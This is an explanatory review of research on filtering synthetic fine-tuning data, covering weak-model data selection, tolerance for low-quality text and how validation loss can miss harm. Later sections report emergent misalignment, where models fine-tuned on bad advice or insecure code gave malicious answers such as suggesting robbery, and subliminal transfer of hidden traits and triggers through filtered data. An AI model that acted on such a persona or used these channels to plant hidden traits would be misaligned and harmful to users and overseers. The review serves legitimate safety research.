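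Superfiltering gets its name from using a weak model to select data for a strong one. The smallest GPT-2, with no further training, selected training examples for LLaMA2 students with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The main dataset, Alpaca, contains 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. GPT-4 then compared each student's responses with those of a student trained on the full dataset.

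The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter student. The score is (wins − losses) / comparisons + 1, so a score of 1 means the student did as well as the one trained on all the data.

| How the examples were selected | 5% of Alpaca | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| For diversity, by clustering | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| By GPT-2's perplexity | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
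| By IFD from the smallest GPT-2 | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| By IFD from GPT2-XL | 1.064 | 1.165 | 1.128 |
| By IFD from LLaMA2-7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

A student trained on 2,600 Alpaca examples, selected using Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) scores from the smallest GPT-2, outperformed one trained on all 52,000. Alpaca is evidently very redundant, since even a random 5% came close to the full dataset, but selecting by IFD was clearly better than selecting at random. Selecting by perplexity from the same GPT-2 model made the student much worse.

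Three human evaluators also compared responses to 100 instructions. The majority preferred the student trained on 5% of Alpaca 50 times and the student trained on the full dataset 32 times, with 18 ties. When GPT-4 had written the answers in the dataset, the result was nearly even, at 49 to 46 with 5 ties. The student trained on 5% of Alpaca scored 45.2 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, compared with 47.0 for the student trained on the full dataset.

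Li and colleagues attribute the success to agreement between weak and strong models about which examples are difficult. The IFD rankings from the smallest GPT-2 and from LLaMA2-7B had a correlation of 0.68 on Alpaca and about 0.8 on two other datasets. The models agreed less at the top of the ranking, where their 5% selections from Alpaca shared only 28% of their examples. The student trained on LLaMA2-7B's selection was also better, as the table shows. GPT-2's main advantage was speed, since it scored the data in 8 minutes and LLaMA2-7B took 161. Scoring with a reward model took 1,400 minutes, and the student trained on that selection lost to the one trained on GPT-2's.

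GPT-2 can therefore be a useful filter even for tasks it can't do well itself. However, all the text in these experiments came from much stronger models. If GPT-2 scored its own answers, the score might not reveal the bad ones. For example, GPT-2 assigns a high probability to a second writing assignment as a continuation of the toaster prompt. IFD also can't detect false answers, because a question about Australia's capital makes both "Sydney" and "Canberra" easier to predict.

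### Reweighting GPT-2's own examples

*Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* uses GPT2-XL to generate labelled examples for eight text classification tasks. Some of the labels are wrong. For example, a review that praises a film about US troops in Afghanistan is labelled "negative". The paper's method, SunGen, learns a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example through a repeated two-step process.

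The inner step trains a classifier $f$ with parameters $\theta$ on the $N$ weighted examples, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss (the SFT loss with a label as the answer):

$$\hat\theta(w)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The outer step tests this classifier on $M$ held-out examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_{\text{robust}}\big(f(x_j,\hat\theta(w)),y_j\big)$$

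Some methods give a generated example more weight if training on it improves results on held-out examples. These held-out examples usually need human labels. SunGen instead holds out more of GPT2-XL's generated text, including its errors, and uses a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels.

This loss is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to all labels other than the stated one. For any text, the losses for the possible labels then add up to a constant, $C$. Suppose there are two labels, and the loss is $\ell$ for the right one and $C-\ell$ for the wrong one. If a random fraction $\eta$ of the held-out labels is wrong, the expected loss is

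$$(1-\eta)\,\ell+\eta\,(C-\ell)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell+\eta C$$

If fewer than half the labels are wrong, anything that lowers this value also lowers $\ell$, the loss on the correct labels. GPT-2's errors are unlikely to be random, so the argument holds only approximately.

Researchers can also use the weights to select a subset of the examples. A small recurrent network averaged 81.6% accuracy on the eight tasks when trained on 200,000 selected examples, compared with 74.4% when trained on unselected examples. DistilBERT, a pretrained student, improved less, from 83.2% to 86.0%. On film reviews, the recurrent network reached 80.0% accuracy with 20,000 selected examples and 78.3% with a million unselected ones.

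A simpler filter, which removes examples with low predicted confidence, was much less dependable. It raised the recurrent network's accuracy on film reviews from 71.5% to 80.0%, but lowered it from 80.5% to 70.4% on Amazon reviews and from 85.0% to 76.9% on Yelp reviews. The paper's explanation is that a confidence cut-off can keep easy, redundant examples and discard difficult ones. SunGen's own selection from the Amazon reviews supports this. According to the RoBERTa classifier, 88.9% of its labels were correct, fewer than the 93.6% in the raw text, yet it trained a better student. (Difficult reviews may also be the ones that this classifier gets wrong.)

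SunGen cannot be applied directly to answers generated for training an assistant. Its loss requires a fixed set of possible labels, and most of the generated examples must have correct labels. Open-ended questions have no fixed set of possible answers, and most of GPT-2's answers to them are probably bad.

### How much bad text a filter leaves

Three numbers determine how clean the filtered text is: the fraction $b$ of the raw text that is bad, the fraction $k_g$ of good text that the filter keeps, and the fraction $k_b$ of bad text that it keeps.

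$$\text{bad share after filtering}=\frac{b\,k_b}{b\,k_b+(1-b)\,k_g}$$

Suppose 400 of 1,000 texts are bad. A filter that keeps 90% of the good texts and 20% of the bad ones lets through 540 good and 80 bad, or 62% of the total. If the student trains only on these 620 texts, the low-quality share $p$ of its training data is 80/620, or 12.9%. The table compares this case with a weaker filter and with a worse generator.

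| Bad share of raw text | Good text kept | Bad text kept | Text that survives | Bad share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 12.9% |
| 40% | 90% | 50% | 74% | 27.0% |
| 95% | 90% | 20% | 23.5% | 80.9% |

The weaker filter lets more text through, so a high survival rate is not evidence of good text. The last row is probably closer to GPT-2's open-ended answers. In that row, about 81% of the text that passes is bad, even though the same filter works well on the first generator. To reduce that share to 12.9%, the filter would have to let through only 0.7% of the bad texts while still keeping 90% of the good ones.

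This calculation treats all good texts as interchangeable. Suppose 60 of the 600 good texts in the first example are of a rare kind, such as answers that ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, and the filter keeps only 18 of these but 522 of the other 540. It has still kept 90% of the good text, and 12.9% of the result is bad, as before. But the rare kind has fallen from 10% of the good text to 3.3%. The developer will only notice this drop by counting each kind separately.

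### Filtering Tülu and SmolTalk

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) found that a strict filter had this effect on text from much stronger generators. The paper studied two public SFT collections, Tülu, with 0.94 million examples, and SmolTalk, with about 1.1 million. Much of the text in both came from large, capable models. Over a third of Tülu is mathematics, and 95% of its examples have a single question and answer. In SmolTalk, 70% of the examples are longer conversations.

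The researchers annotated both collections with Magpie, a framework that uses a language model to label each example. The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, assigned one of 12 task categories, rated the prompt from "very poor" to "excellent", and estimated the difficulty. Each response also received a quality score, from 0 to 5 for longer conversations and on a continuous scale for single exchanges. Magpie's prompts originally covered only the first exchange, so the researchers changed them to cover the whole conversation. More than 80% of the prompts in each collection were rated good or excellent. In single exchanges, better prompts generally had better responses, so filtering on response quality also tends to remove poorly written prompts.

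Djuhera and colleagues first filtered on quality alone, using samples of about 100,000 examples from each collection. They kept examples with excellent prompts if the response scored 5, the maximum, in a longer conversation or above the median in a single exchange. About 80,000 examples remained, of which 12% were requests for information, compared with 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk. They then relaxed the thresholds slightly to restore categories that had shrunk, which added 3,000 examples. They applied this second recipe to the full collections to produce TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples.

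The table shows how a Llama-3.1-8B student scored after SFT, before any preference training. GSM8K tests school mathematics and HumanEval tests programming.

| Training set | Examples | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu sample | 100,000 | 66.03 | 65.88 | 50.61 | 48.07 |
| SmolTalk sample | 100,000 | 65.66 | 67.70 | 52.44 | 48.88 |
| Quality filter only | 80,000 | 64.38 | 66.64 | 48.76 | 48.33 |
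| Quality and task category | 83,000 | 63.94 | 69.45 | 51.22 | 48.55 |
| Tülu | 940,000 | 74.09 | 74.37 | 58.54 | 50.32 |
| SmolTalk | 1,100,000 | 74.51 | 74.75 | 54.51 | 51.38 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 74.84 | 74.84 | 56.49 | 51.62 |

The quality-only set did worse on programming and instruction following than either of the samples it came from. Adding 3,000 examples recovered most of the loss in programming, but Llama's IFEval score fell slightly further, while the score for the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 49.19 to 52.50. TuluTalk had the highest average for both students, but it led SmolTalk by only 0.24 points for Llama and 0.40 for SmolLM2. The stronger result is that TuluTalk matched SmolTalk with 27% fewer examples. Since most of the original text was already good, these scores don't show how well the same method would work on a collection full of GPT-2's failures.

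### Traits that pass through filtered text

All these filters check individual texts for faults. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a generator can pass on a trait that no individual text reveals, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The generator is given a preference through a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes every output that contains anything other than numbers. A student model that starts from the same base model as the generator is trained on the remaining outputs by ordinary SFT. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

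Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 filtered sequences per trait. When the generator's hidden instruction favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a generator with no such instruction, named him in about 0.06%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish sequences with a trait from control sequences, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance.

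Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In a variant that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, the generator answers Alpaca instructions while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom. A language-model judge is given the target preference and removes answers with even subtle signs of it, but student models still acquire it. Later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models can often identify these traces. A better filter might therefore catch more in prose than in number sequences.

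Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the generator and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this between Qwen and OLMo models with preferences for cats, dogs and tigers, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time after training on OLMo's numbers, compared with 2.0% before.

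This condition has exceptions, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked mainly with versions of Pythia-160M, a model slightly larger than the smallest GPT-2. When the generator and student were the same model, 97% of the student runs showed a stronger preference than every control run, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two models differed in both their random starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of runs did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points. A few of those runs showed large increases, up to 61 points.

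Transfer has also failed, or nearly failed, between models that share a base. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports none in Llama 3.1. It also reports that the effect in Qwen largely disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction before the conversation) differed between training and testing. In one set-up, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from training and in 12.9% with an empty one.

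The training method also affects whether a trait transfers from generator to student, but researchers disagree about how. LoRA trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank, instead of all the model's parameters. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the parameters, and concluded that LoRA causes the effect. Feng and colleagues saw very little transfer with full training. After training on 25,800 sequences from a generator with a preference for cats, a fully trained student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one trained with LoRA at rank 1. But they found that full training can transfer the trait given far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full training in Pythia-160M, so choosing full training offers only limited protection.

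Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to regularization, meaning constraints on how far or how freely training can change a model. They saw the same pattern in preference training when they used DPO to train students on pairs selected to carry a hidden bias. A larger β strengthened the transfer, and they saw none with a small β.

A trait may also fail to transfer if the generator never acts on it in the training text, because the student then has little evidence from which to learn it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger for refusals passed weakly or not at all to students trained on a generator's sampled text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that transfer mostly disappears when the loss excludes the rare positions where generators with different traits would predict different tokens. To find these positions,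 though, a developer would need some idea of which trait to look for.

Generating more text and filtering it more strictly may not help either. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that larger training sets can make a generator's traits easier to recover from the student, even after a filter has removed the explicit cues.

Hidden transfer from GPT-2 to a current student model is likely to be weak because the two do not share a base model, so GPT-2's visible faults are the greater concern. The risk of hidden transfer is higher when GPT-2 writes text for another copy of GPT-2, or when a developer avoids weak text by having a strong model write its own training examples.

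## How much low-quality text fine-tuning tolerates

Every practical filter lets some bad text through, so a developer needs to know how much of it a student can train on before its answers get noticeably worse. Researchers have tested this by varying the low-quality share, $p$, and evaluating the student at each value. Their results range from measurable harm at 10% to almost none at 25%, partly because they raised $p$ in different ways.

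### Replacing good examples or adding bad ones

A replacement experiment keeps the size of the training set fixed and swaps good examples for bad ones. An addition experiment keeps all the good examples and puts bad ones on top. With $G$ good examples, reaching a share $p$ by addition takes $B$ bad ones:

$$B=\frac{p}{1-p}\,G$$

The table starts from 10,000 good examples in both cases.

| Low-quality share | Replacement: good + bad | Addition: good + bad |
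|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 + 1,000 | 10,000 + 1,111 |
| 20% | 8,000 + 2,000 | 10,000 + 2,500 |
| 50% | 5,000 + 5,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 |
| 80% | 2,000 + 8,000 | 10,000 + 40,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 + 9,000 | 10,000 + 90,000 |

When low-quality text makes up 80% of the training data, replacing good examples leaves the student with only a fifth of them, while adding low-quality examples keeps all the good ones but makes each pass through the data five times as long.

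If a student model does worse after 8,000 of its 10,000 good training examples are replaced with bad ones, the cause may be the bad examples or the loss of good ones. To tell which, a researcher has to train another student on only the remaining 2,000 good examples. If that student does just as badly, the bad examples did no harm.

Adding low-quality text to a set of good examples also adds training steps, which can hurt the student even when the text is good. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that LLaMA-3 models answered factual questions best after fine-tuning on only 240 examples, and that more examples often made them significantly worse. The right comparison is a student that trains only on the good examples, repeating them until it has taken the same number of steps.

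Replacement experiments help a developer with a fixed training budget decide whether to use cheap text instead of expensive text, while addition experiments help one who already has good examples decide whether to add cheap text to them. Filtering is the reverse of addition, because it removes bad texts without putting good ones in their place. The imperfect filter in the earlier example left 540 good texts and 80 bad ones, and a perfect filter would have left only the 540 good ones. Replacement results tend to overstate the gain from better filtering because they compare that mix with 620 good texts.

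### Opposite results at the same share

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ran both experiments on the same two tasks: answering questions about a long text and writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4o generated the synthetic examples, and the student models were the smallest GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each student's score is its loss on held-out human examples, so lower is better.

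The replacement experiments started with 22,040 human question-answer pairs and 20,000 human stories, and replaced a share of them with generated text. The loss rose with that share for all three students on both tasks, and was already higher at 10%. Two other students about the same size as the 1-billion-parameter Llama, including GPT2-XL, gave similar results.

The addition experiments started with far less human data, 2,204 pairs and 2,000 stories. On the question-answering task, adding generated pairs generally lowered the loss, although the 1-billion-parameter student got worse again when the generated share reached 80%, or about 8,800 pairs. So a 50% share did harm when generated pairs replaced 11,020 human pairs in a large set, but generally helped when they were added to a small set and doubled its size. This agrees with the classification experiments, where GPT-2's sentences were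 most useful to students with few human examples.

On the story task, however, generated text did harm in both experiments. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between GPT-4o's stories and the human ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between generated and human examples was about 0.01 for question answering but between 2.5 and 3.0 for stories. GPT-4o's endings also differed in length from the human ones. The generated stories were more diverse by the paper's measure, but this didn't make up for the mismatch.

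The results for the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, are harder to interpret. The main text describes a general improvement on question answering as the generated share rises, but an appendix reports that this student overfitted. Its training loss dropped suddenly after each pass at shares of 60% and 80%, which suggests that it was memorising. The paper's explanation is that the generated pairs resembled the human ones so closely that adding them was like training for more epochs, which could help a small student but not a large one.

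GPT-4o's text is not low-quality in the way that GPT-2's is. A GPT-4o story ending can be fluent, sensible and still unlike the endings that people wrote for this dataset, and the test loss penalises that difference whether or not a reader would mind it. The early rise at 10% therefore shows that students pick up even a small share of foreign text. It doesn't show that their answers became bad. (Zhu and colleagues note that it agrees with theoretical work in which even 1% of generated data can do lasting damage, a result for simple regression models.)

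### The 20% limit in the Pythia study

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit claim about how much synthetic text is safe, in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They concluded that models stay stable with up to 20% synthetic text and degrade clearly beyond 30%. Their student models were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and most experiments used the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

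The researchers first fine-tuned each model on human examples for a task. They then used that model to generate new examples, mixed these unfiltered with human examples at a fixed total, and trained the same model on the mixture. The table shows scores on five tasks and the loss relative to the 0% column.

| Task | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | Relative loss at 20% | Relative loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
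| Common sense | 58.3 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 | 2% | 7% |
| School mathematics | 24.1 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 5% | 20% |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 | 4% | 13% |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 | 1% | 5% |
| Programming | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 7% | 22% |

Scores fell at every step on every task. Du and colleagues describe the results up to 20% as "within 3%" of the baseline. That is true in percentage points, but in relative terms mathematics fell by 5% and programming by 7%. They call this range stable largely because the drops weren't statistically significant. But the programming test has only 164 problems, so a drop of 1.3 points is about two problems, and an experiment with three runs per setting could easily miss a real effect of that size.

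The decline steepens between 20 and 30%. On four of the five tasks it then slows again, so the data fit a change in slope better than an abrupt drop.

The set-up also limits how far the 20% figure applies to weak text. Each student trained on text from a fine-tuned copy of itself, so the synthetic text was roughly as good as the student's own output. GPT-2's answers would be much worse than a current student's, and the experiment doesn't show that a mixture containing 20% of such text would be safe. Every student had also trained on the human examples for three epochs before training on the mixture. Results may differ for a student that trains on good and bad text together from the start.

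Du and colleagues also concluded that larger students tolerate more synthetic text. With 30% synthetic text, the smallest Pythia lost 38% of its mathematics score and the largest lost 16%, but the smallest lost fewer percentage points (3.1, compared with 4.5). Each student wrote its own synthetic text, and the largest solved 28.6% of the test problems before the mixing, compared with 8.2% for the smallest, so the larger students also had better text to learn from. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the student's size from the effect of the generator's quality.

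The paper also has internal errors. It proposes a formula for the safe share for a model with $N$ parameters, $12\%+3.5\%\times\log_{10}(N/10^9)$, and reports that it closely fits the paper's estimates. The formula gives 10.6% for the smallest model and 15.8% for the largest, but the estimates are 15% and 27%.

A second error affects the advice on monitoring. Du and colleagues recommend tracking calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because they found that it worsens before accuracy falls. They report that after one round with 30% synthetic text, the calibration error on mathematics rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy fell only from 24.1% to 23.8%. But three other tables in the paper give the accuracy in this condition as 19.3%. If that number is right, accuracy had already fallen by a fifth, so the rise in calibration error gave no early warning.

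Du and colleagues argue that their limit justifies existing practice, because three well-known methods used about 10 to 20% synthetic text. They give 15% for STaR, which trains a model on its own verified solutions, 10% for Self-Instruct, which generates instructions and answers, and 20% for Constitutional AI, which trains a model using its own critiques. They show no calculation for these figures, and they cite the wrong paper for Constitutional AI. They also describe Self-Instruct as generating 52,000 instructions from 175 human-written ones, which is hard to reconcile with 10%. The 10% figure depends on counting other instruction data that they don't identify. Even if the figures were accurate, they would not support the limit, because all three methods check or guide their text in some way, whereas the Pythia experiment used raw output.

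### Sweeps with wrong answers

The number of bad synthetic examples in the Pythia study was unknown. Other researchers have controlled this number by adding known errors to the training set. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, built a dataset of true and false answers with matching explanations, and found that the proportion of false answers was closely related to the student's scores on various benchmarks.

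Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this tolerance most systematically. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 6,913 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, varying the share of corrupted solutions from 10 to 100%. To make the errors realistic, they sorted a model's real mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted one mistake into each solution to be corrupted and recalculated everything that followed from it. In one example, multiplying instead of dividing gives a class 72 students instead of 18.

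The researchers gave the student two attempts at each test problem and counted it as solved if either was right. When trained on clean solutions, the student solved 43.6% of the problems. Averaged over all the kinds of corruption, this share fell steadily with each increase in corrupt solutions, reaching 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the students' scores to about 60%, but it used an answer key, which preference training doesn't have.

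The kind of error mattered as well as the number. The student's score fell most when the working was correct but the final answer was wrong, and least when the working was wrong but the answer was right. A mistake in the first equation did more damage than one in the last. The worst combination lowered the score by 43.57 points, which was almost everything the student had learned. In this experiment, training with errors in 100% of the examples therefore caused anything from a moderate loss to an almost total one.

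GPT-4o was much more resistant. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in each of four fields, with 10 to 90% of the answers wrong. A language-model judge graded its answers to about 100 new questions per field. For training sets with obvious errors, the table gives the number of answers the judge rated poor or dangerous.

| Field | No fine-tuning | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
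|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 57 | 84 |
| Health | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 55 | 75 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 |

This measure barely changed until half of the training answers were wrong, although the abstract claims that 10 to 25% of incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance. The body of the paper also describes the effect of 10 to 25% as insignificant. The top grades give the abstract some support. The judge rated 78 of the original model's legal answers excellent, but after fine-tuning with 10% wrong answers, it rated only 9 excellent and another 86 good. However, Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-4o as their 0% point and never fine-tuned it on correct answers alone. The correct examples may therefore have caused this drop, for instance by teaching a plainer style than GPT-4o's own.

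### Why the limits differ

No single threshold fits all these results. Harm appeared at 10% in one, between 20 and 30% in another, at around 50% in a third, and in proportion to the errors in a fourth. Several factors could explain the differences, and a limit from one set-up is of little use in another unless those factors match.

One factor is how much the student depends on the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o could answer 96 to 100% of the questions acceptably before fine-tuning, and the correct half of its training set agreed with what it had already learned. OLMo-2-1B could solve only 22% of the mathematics problems in one attempt before fine-tuning, so it had to learn much of the task from the examples. This dependence is partly due to the student's size, but a large student would also depend on the fine-tuning data for a task that its pretraining didn't cover.

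The sampling method could explain why training GPT-4o on 50% wrong answers produced only about 10% bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues tested the model at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so a habit that it would follow in 30% of its samples at temperature 1 may never appear. A model that reproduced the training mixture would give far more bad answers at temperature 1.

The threshold also depends partly on the measure. Test loss changes smoothly and is sensitive to small shifts in style, while a count of dangerous answers stays at zero until something goes badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues would probably have found a higher limit if they had used a judge, and Ouyang and colleagues would probably have found a lower one if they had used test loss.

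None of these sweeps used text from GPT-2 or a similar generator. The obvious errors in the GPT-4o experiment are perhaps the nearest equivalent for a strong student, and they suggest that such a student could ignore a fair amount of nonsense if most of the examples were good. But those wrong answers still addressed the question, which much of GPT-2's text fails to do. A student trained on that text could therefore keep its knowledge but still learn to respond to some requests with another writing assignment.

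### Why validation loss can miss the damage

Developers usually monitor fine-tuning with validation loss, the SFT loss on examples held out from training. This loss can stay almost flat while a large share of the student's answers become bad. The reason is easiest to see for an ideal student that reproduces the training mixture exactly and can't tell from the prompt which source an answer came from.

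Let $g(y\mid x)$ be the probability of an answer under the good source and $b(y\mid x)$ its probability under the weak generator. The student's probability is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=(1-p)\,g(y\mid x)+p\,b(y\mid x)\;\ge\;(1-p)\,g(y\mid x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln\pi(y\mid x)\;\le\;-\ln g(y\mid x)-\ln(1-p)$$

Compared with a student that has learned the good source perfectly, this one loses at most $-\ln(1-p)$ on a whole answer, however long the answer is and however terrible the weak text. Developers normally report loss per token, which makes the difference smaller still. The table assumes answers of 200 tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

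| Low-quality share | Most extra loss per answer, in nats | Most extra loss per token | Bad answers when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.0005 | 1 in 10 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.0011 | 1 in 5 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0035 | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.0115 | 9 in 10 |

If the loss on good text were 1 nat per token, a 20% share of low-quality text would raise it by about 0.1%. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide an increase that small.

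The loss is so small because, at each position in validation, the student is given the correct answer so far and predicts only the next token. Suppose a good answer about bread starts with "Yeast", which has a probability of 50% under the good source and 1% under the weak one. With $p$ at 20%, the student gives it a probability of $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.01$, or 40.2%, which adds 0.218 nats to the ideal loss. After "Yeast", the probability that the answer comes from the good source is 99.5%, so the student predicts the other 199 tokens almost as well as the ideal, and together they add at most another 0.005 nats.

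When the student writes its own answer, it isn't given a good first word. One time in five, it starts the way the weak generator would and continues in that style to the end. Users care about how often the student starts a good answer, but validation loss measures how well it continues one it has been given.

A real student's loss on good text may rise by more than this bound, because the student has finite data and, in a replacement experiment, fewer good examples. The bound is also larger per token for short answers. For a 12-token story ending, a 10% share could add almost 0.009 nats per token, about 17 times as much as for a 200-token answer. A large rise in loss is therefore still a sign of a problem, but a small rise does not rule one out.

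Validation loss is even more misleading if the validation set comes from the same mixture as the training set. A student that reproduces the mixture exactly, including its bad answers, then has the lowest possible loss, and a student that had learned only the good answers would have a higher one. Weak text is also often repetitive and easy to predict, so raising its share can lower the average loss. Du and colleagues similarly found that perplexity sometimes improved while performance got worse. To find out how many answers are bad, a developer has to sample complete answers from the student and grade them.

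### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

Grading only answers from the training domain may still miss harm from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary bad advice can also make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers. They tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent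 or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

In one experiment, researchers kept the training set at 6,000 answers and varied the share that were incorrect. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health and at 75% for code. They warn that an attacker who chooses the examples can influence a model with much smaller fractions, so these figures aren't lower limits.

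The model's internal activity changed at a lower share of bad data than its answers did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, and found one that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones, and that strengthening a bad character lowers the loss by making the wrong answers in the training set more likely, but also makes the model behave badly elsewhere.

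Ouyang and colleagues tested for the same effect with different results. In finance, misaligned answers appeared only when at least 75% of the training data was wrong, and in programming they never appeared. (Their results for health are identical to those for finance, which looks like a copying error, so they can't be set against the 25% that Wang and colleagues found.)

In a later study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suggest that a low misalignment rate on such questions can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. They then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which makes the prompt look more like the training data. With 20% insecure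 code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these prompts 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. They found some misalignment of this kind even with only 5% insecure code.

A weaker version of the effect appeared with recipes. When 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and was as truthful as before. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

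In these mixtures, the prompt reveals the source, which violates the assumption behind the bound on validation loss. Insecure code made up 20% of the examples overall, but 100% of those with programming prompts and none of the conversations. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of request. The same problem can arise with weak generators. A developer might use GPT-2 only for a neglected category, such as short poems. Even if GPT-2's overall share were 5%, well under every proposed limit, the student would still learn poetry entirely from GPT-2.

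In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that test prompts tended to get more harmful answers the closer they were to the training data in the base model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation and found no common direction of misalignment across models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) defend that explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open-weight models, and amplifying single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. Both groups would expect prompts near the bad data to be a sensible place to look for harmful answers, and perhaps the most likely place to find them.

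The number and choice of bad examples matter separately from their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and got misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on only a random 5% of the set, fewer than 300 examples, produced a slightly higher rate, while training on 1% had little effect. The rate varied from about 20 to 60% depending on which 5% they used. Every example in these training sets was bad, so $p$ was 100% throughout.

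Influence scores, which estimate how much each example contributes to the misaligned answers, determined which examples to remove. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. In a set that was half good advice and half bad, an ordinary safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, and did so better than the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence reduced misaligned answers at least as much. A filter that recognises bad examples more accurately may therefore not prevent more harm.

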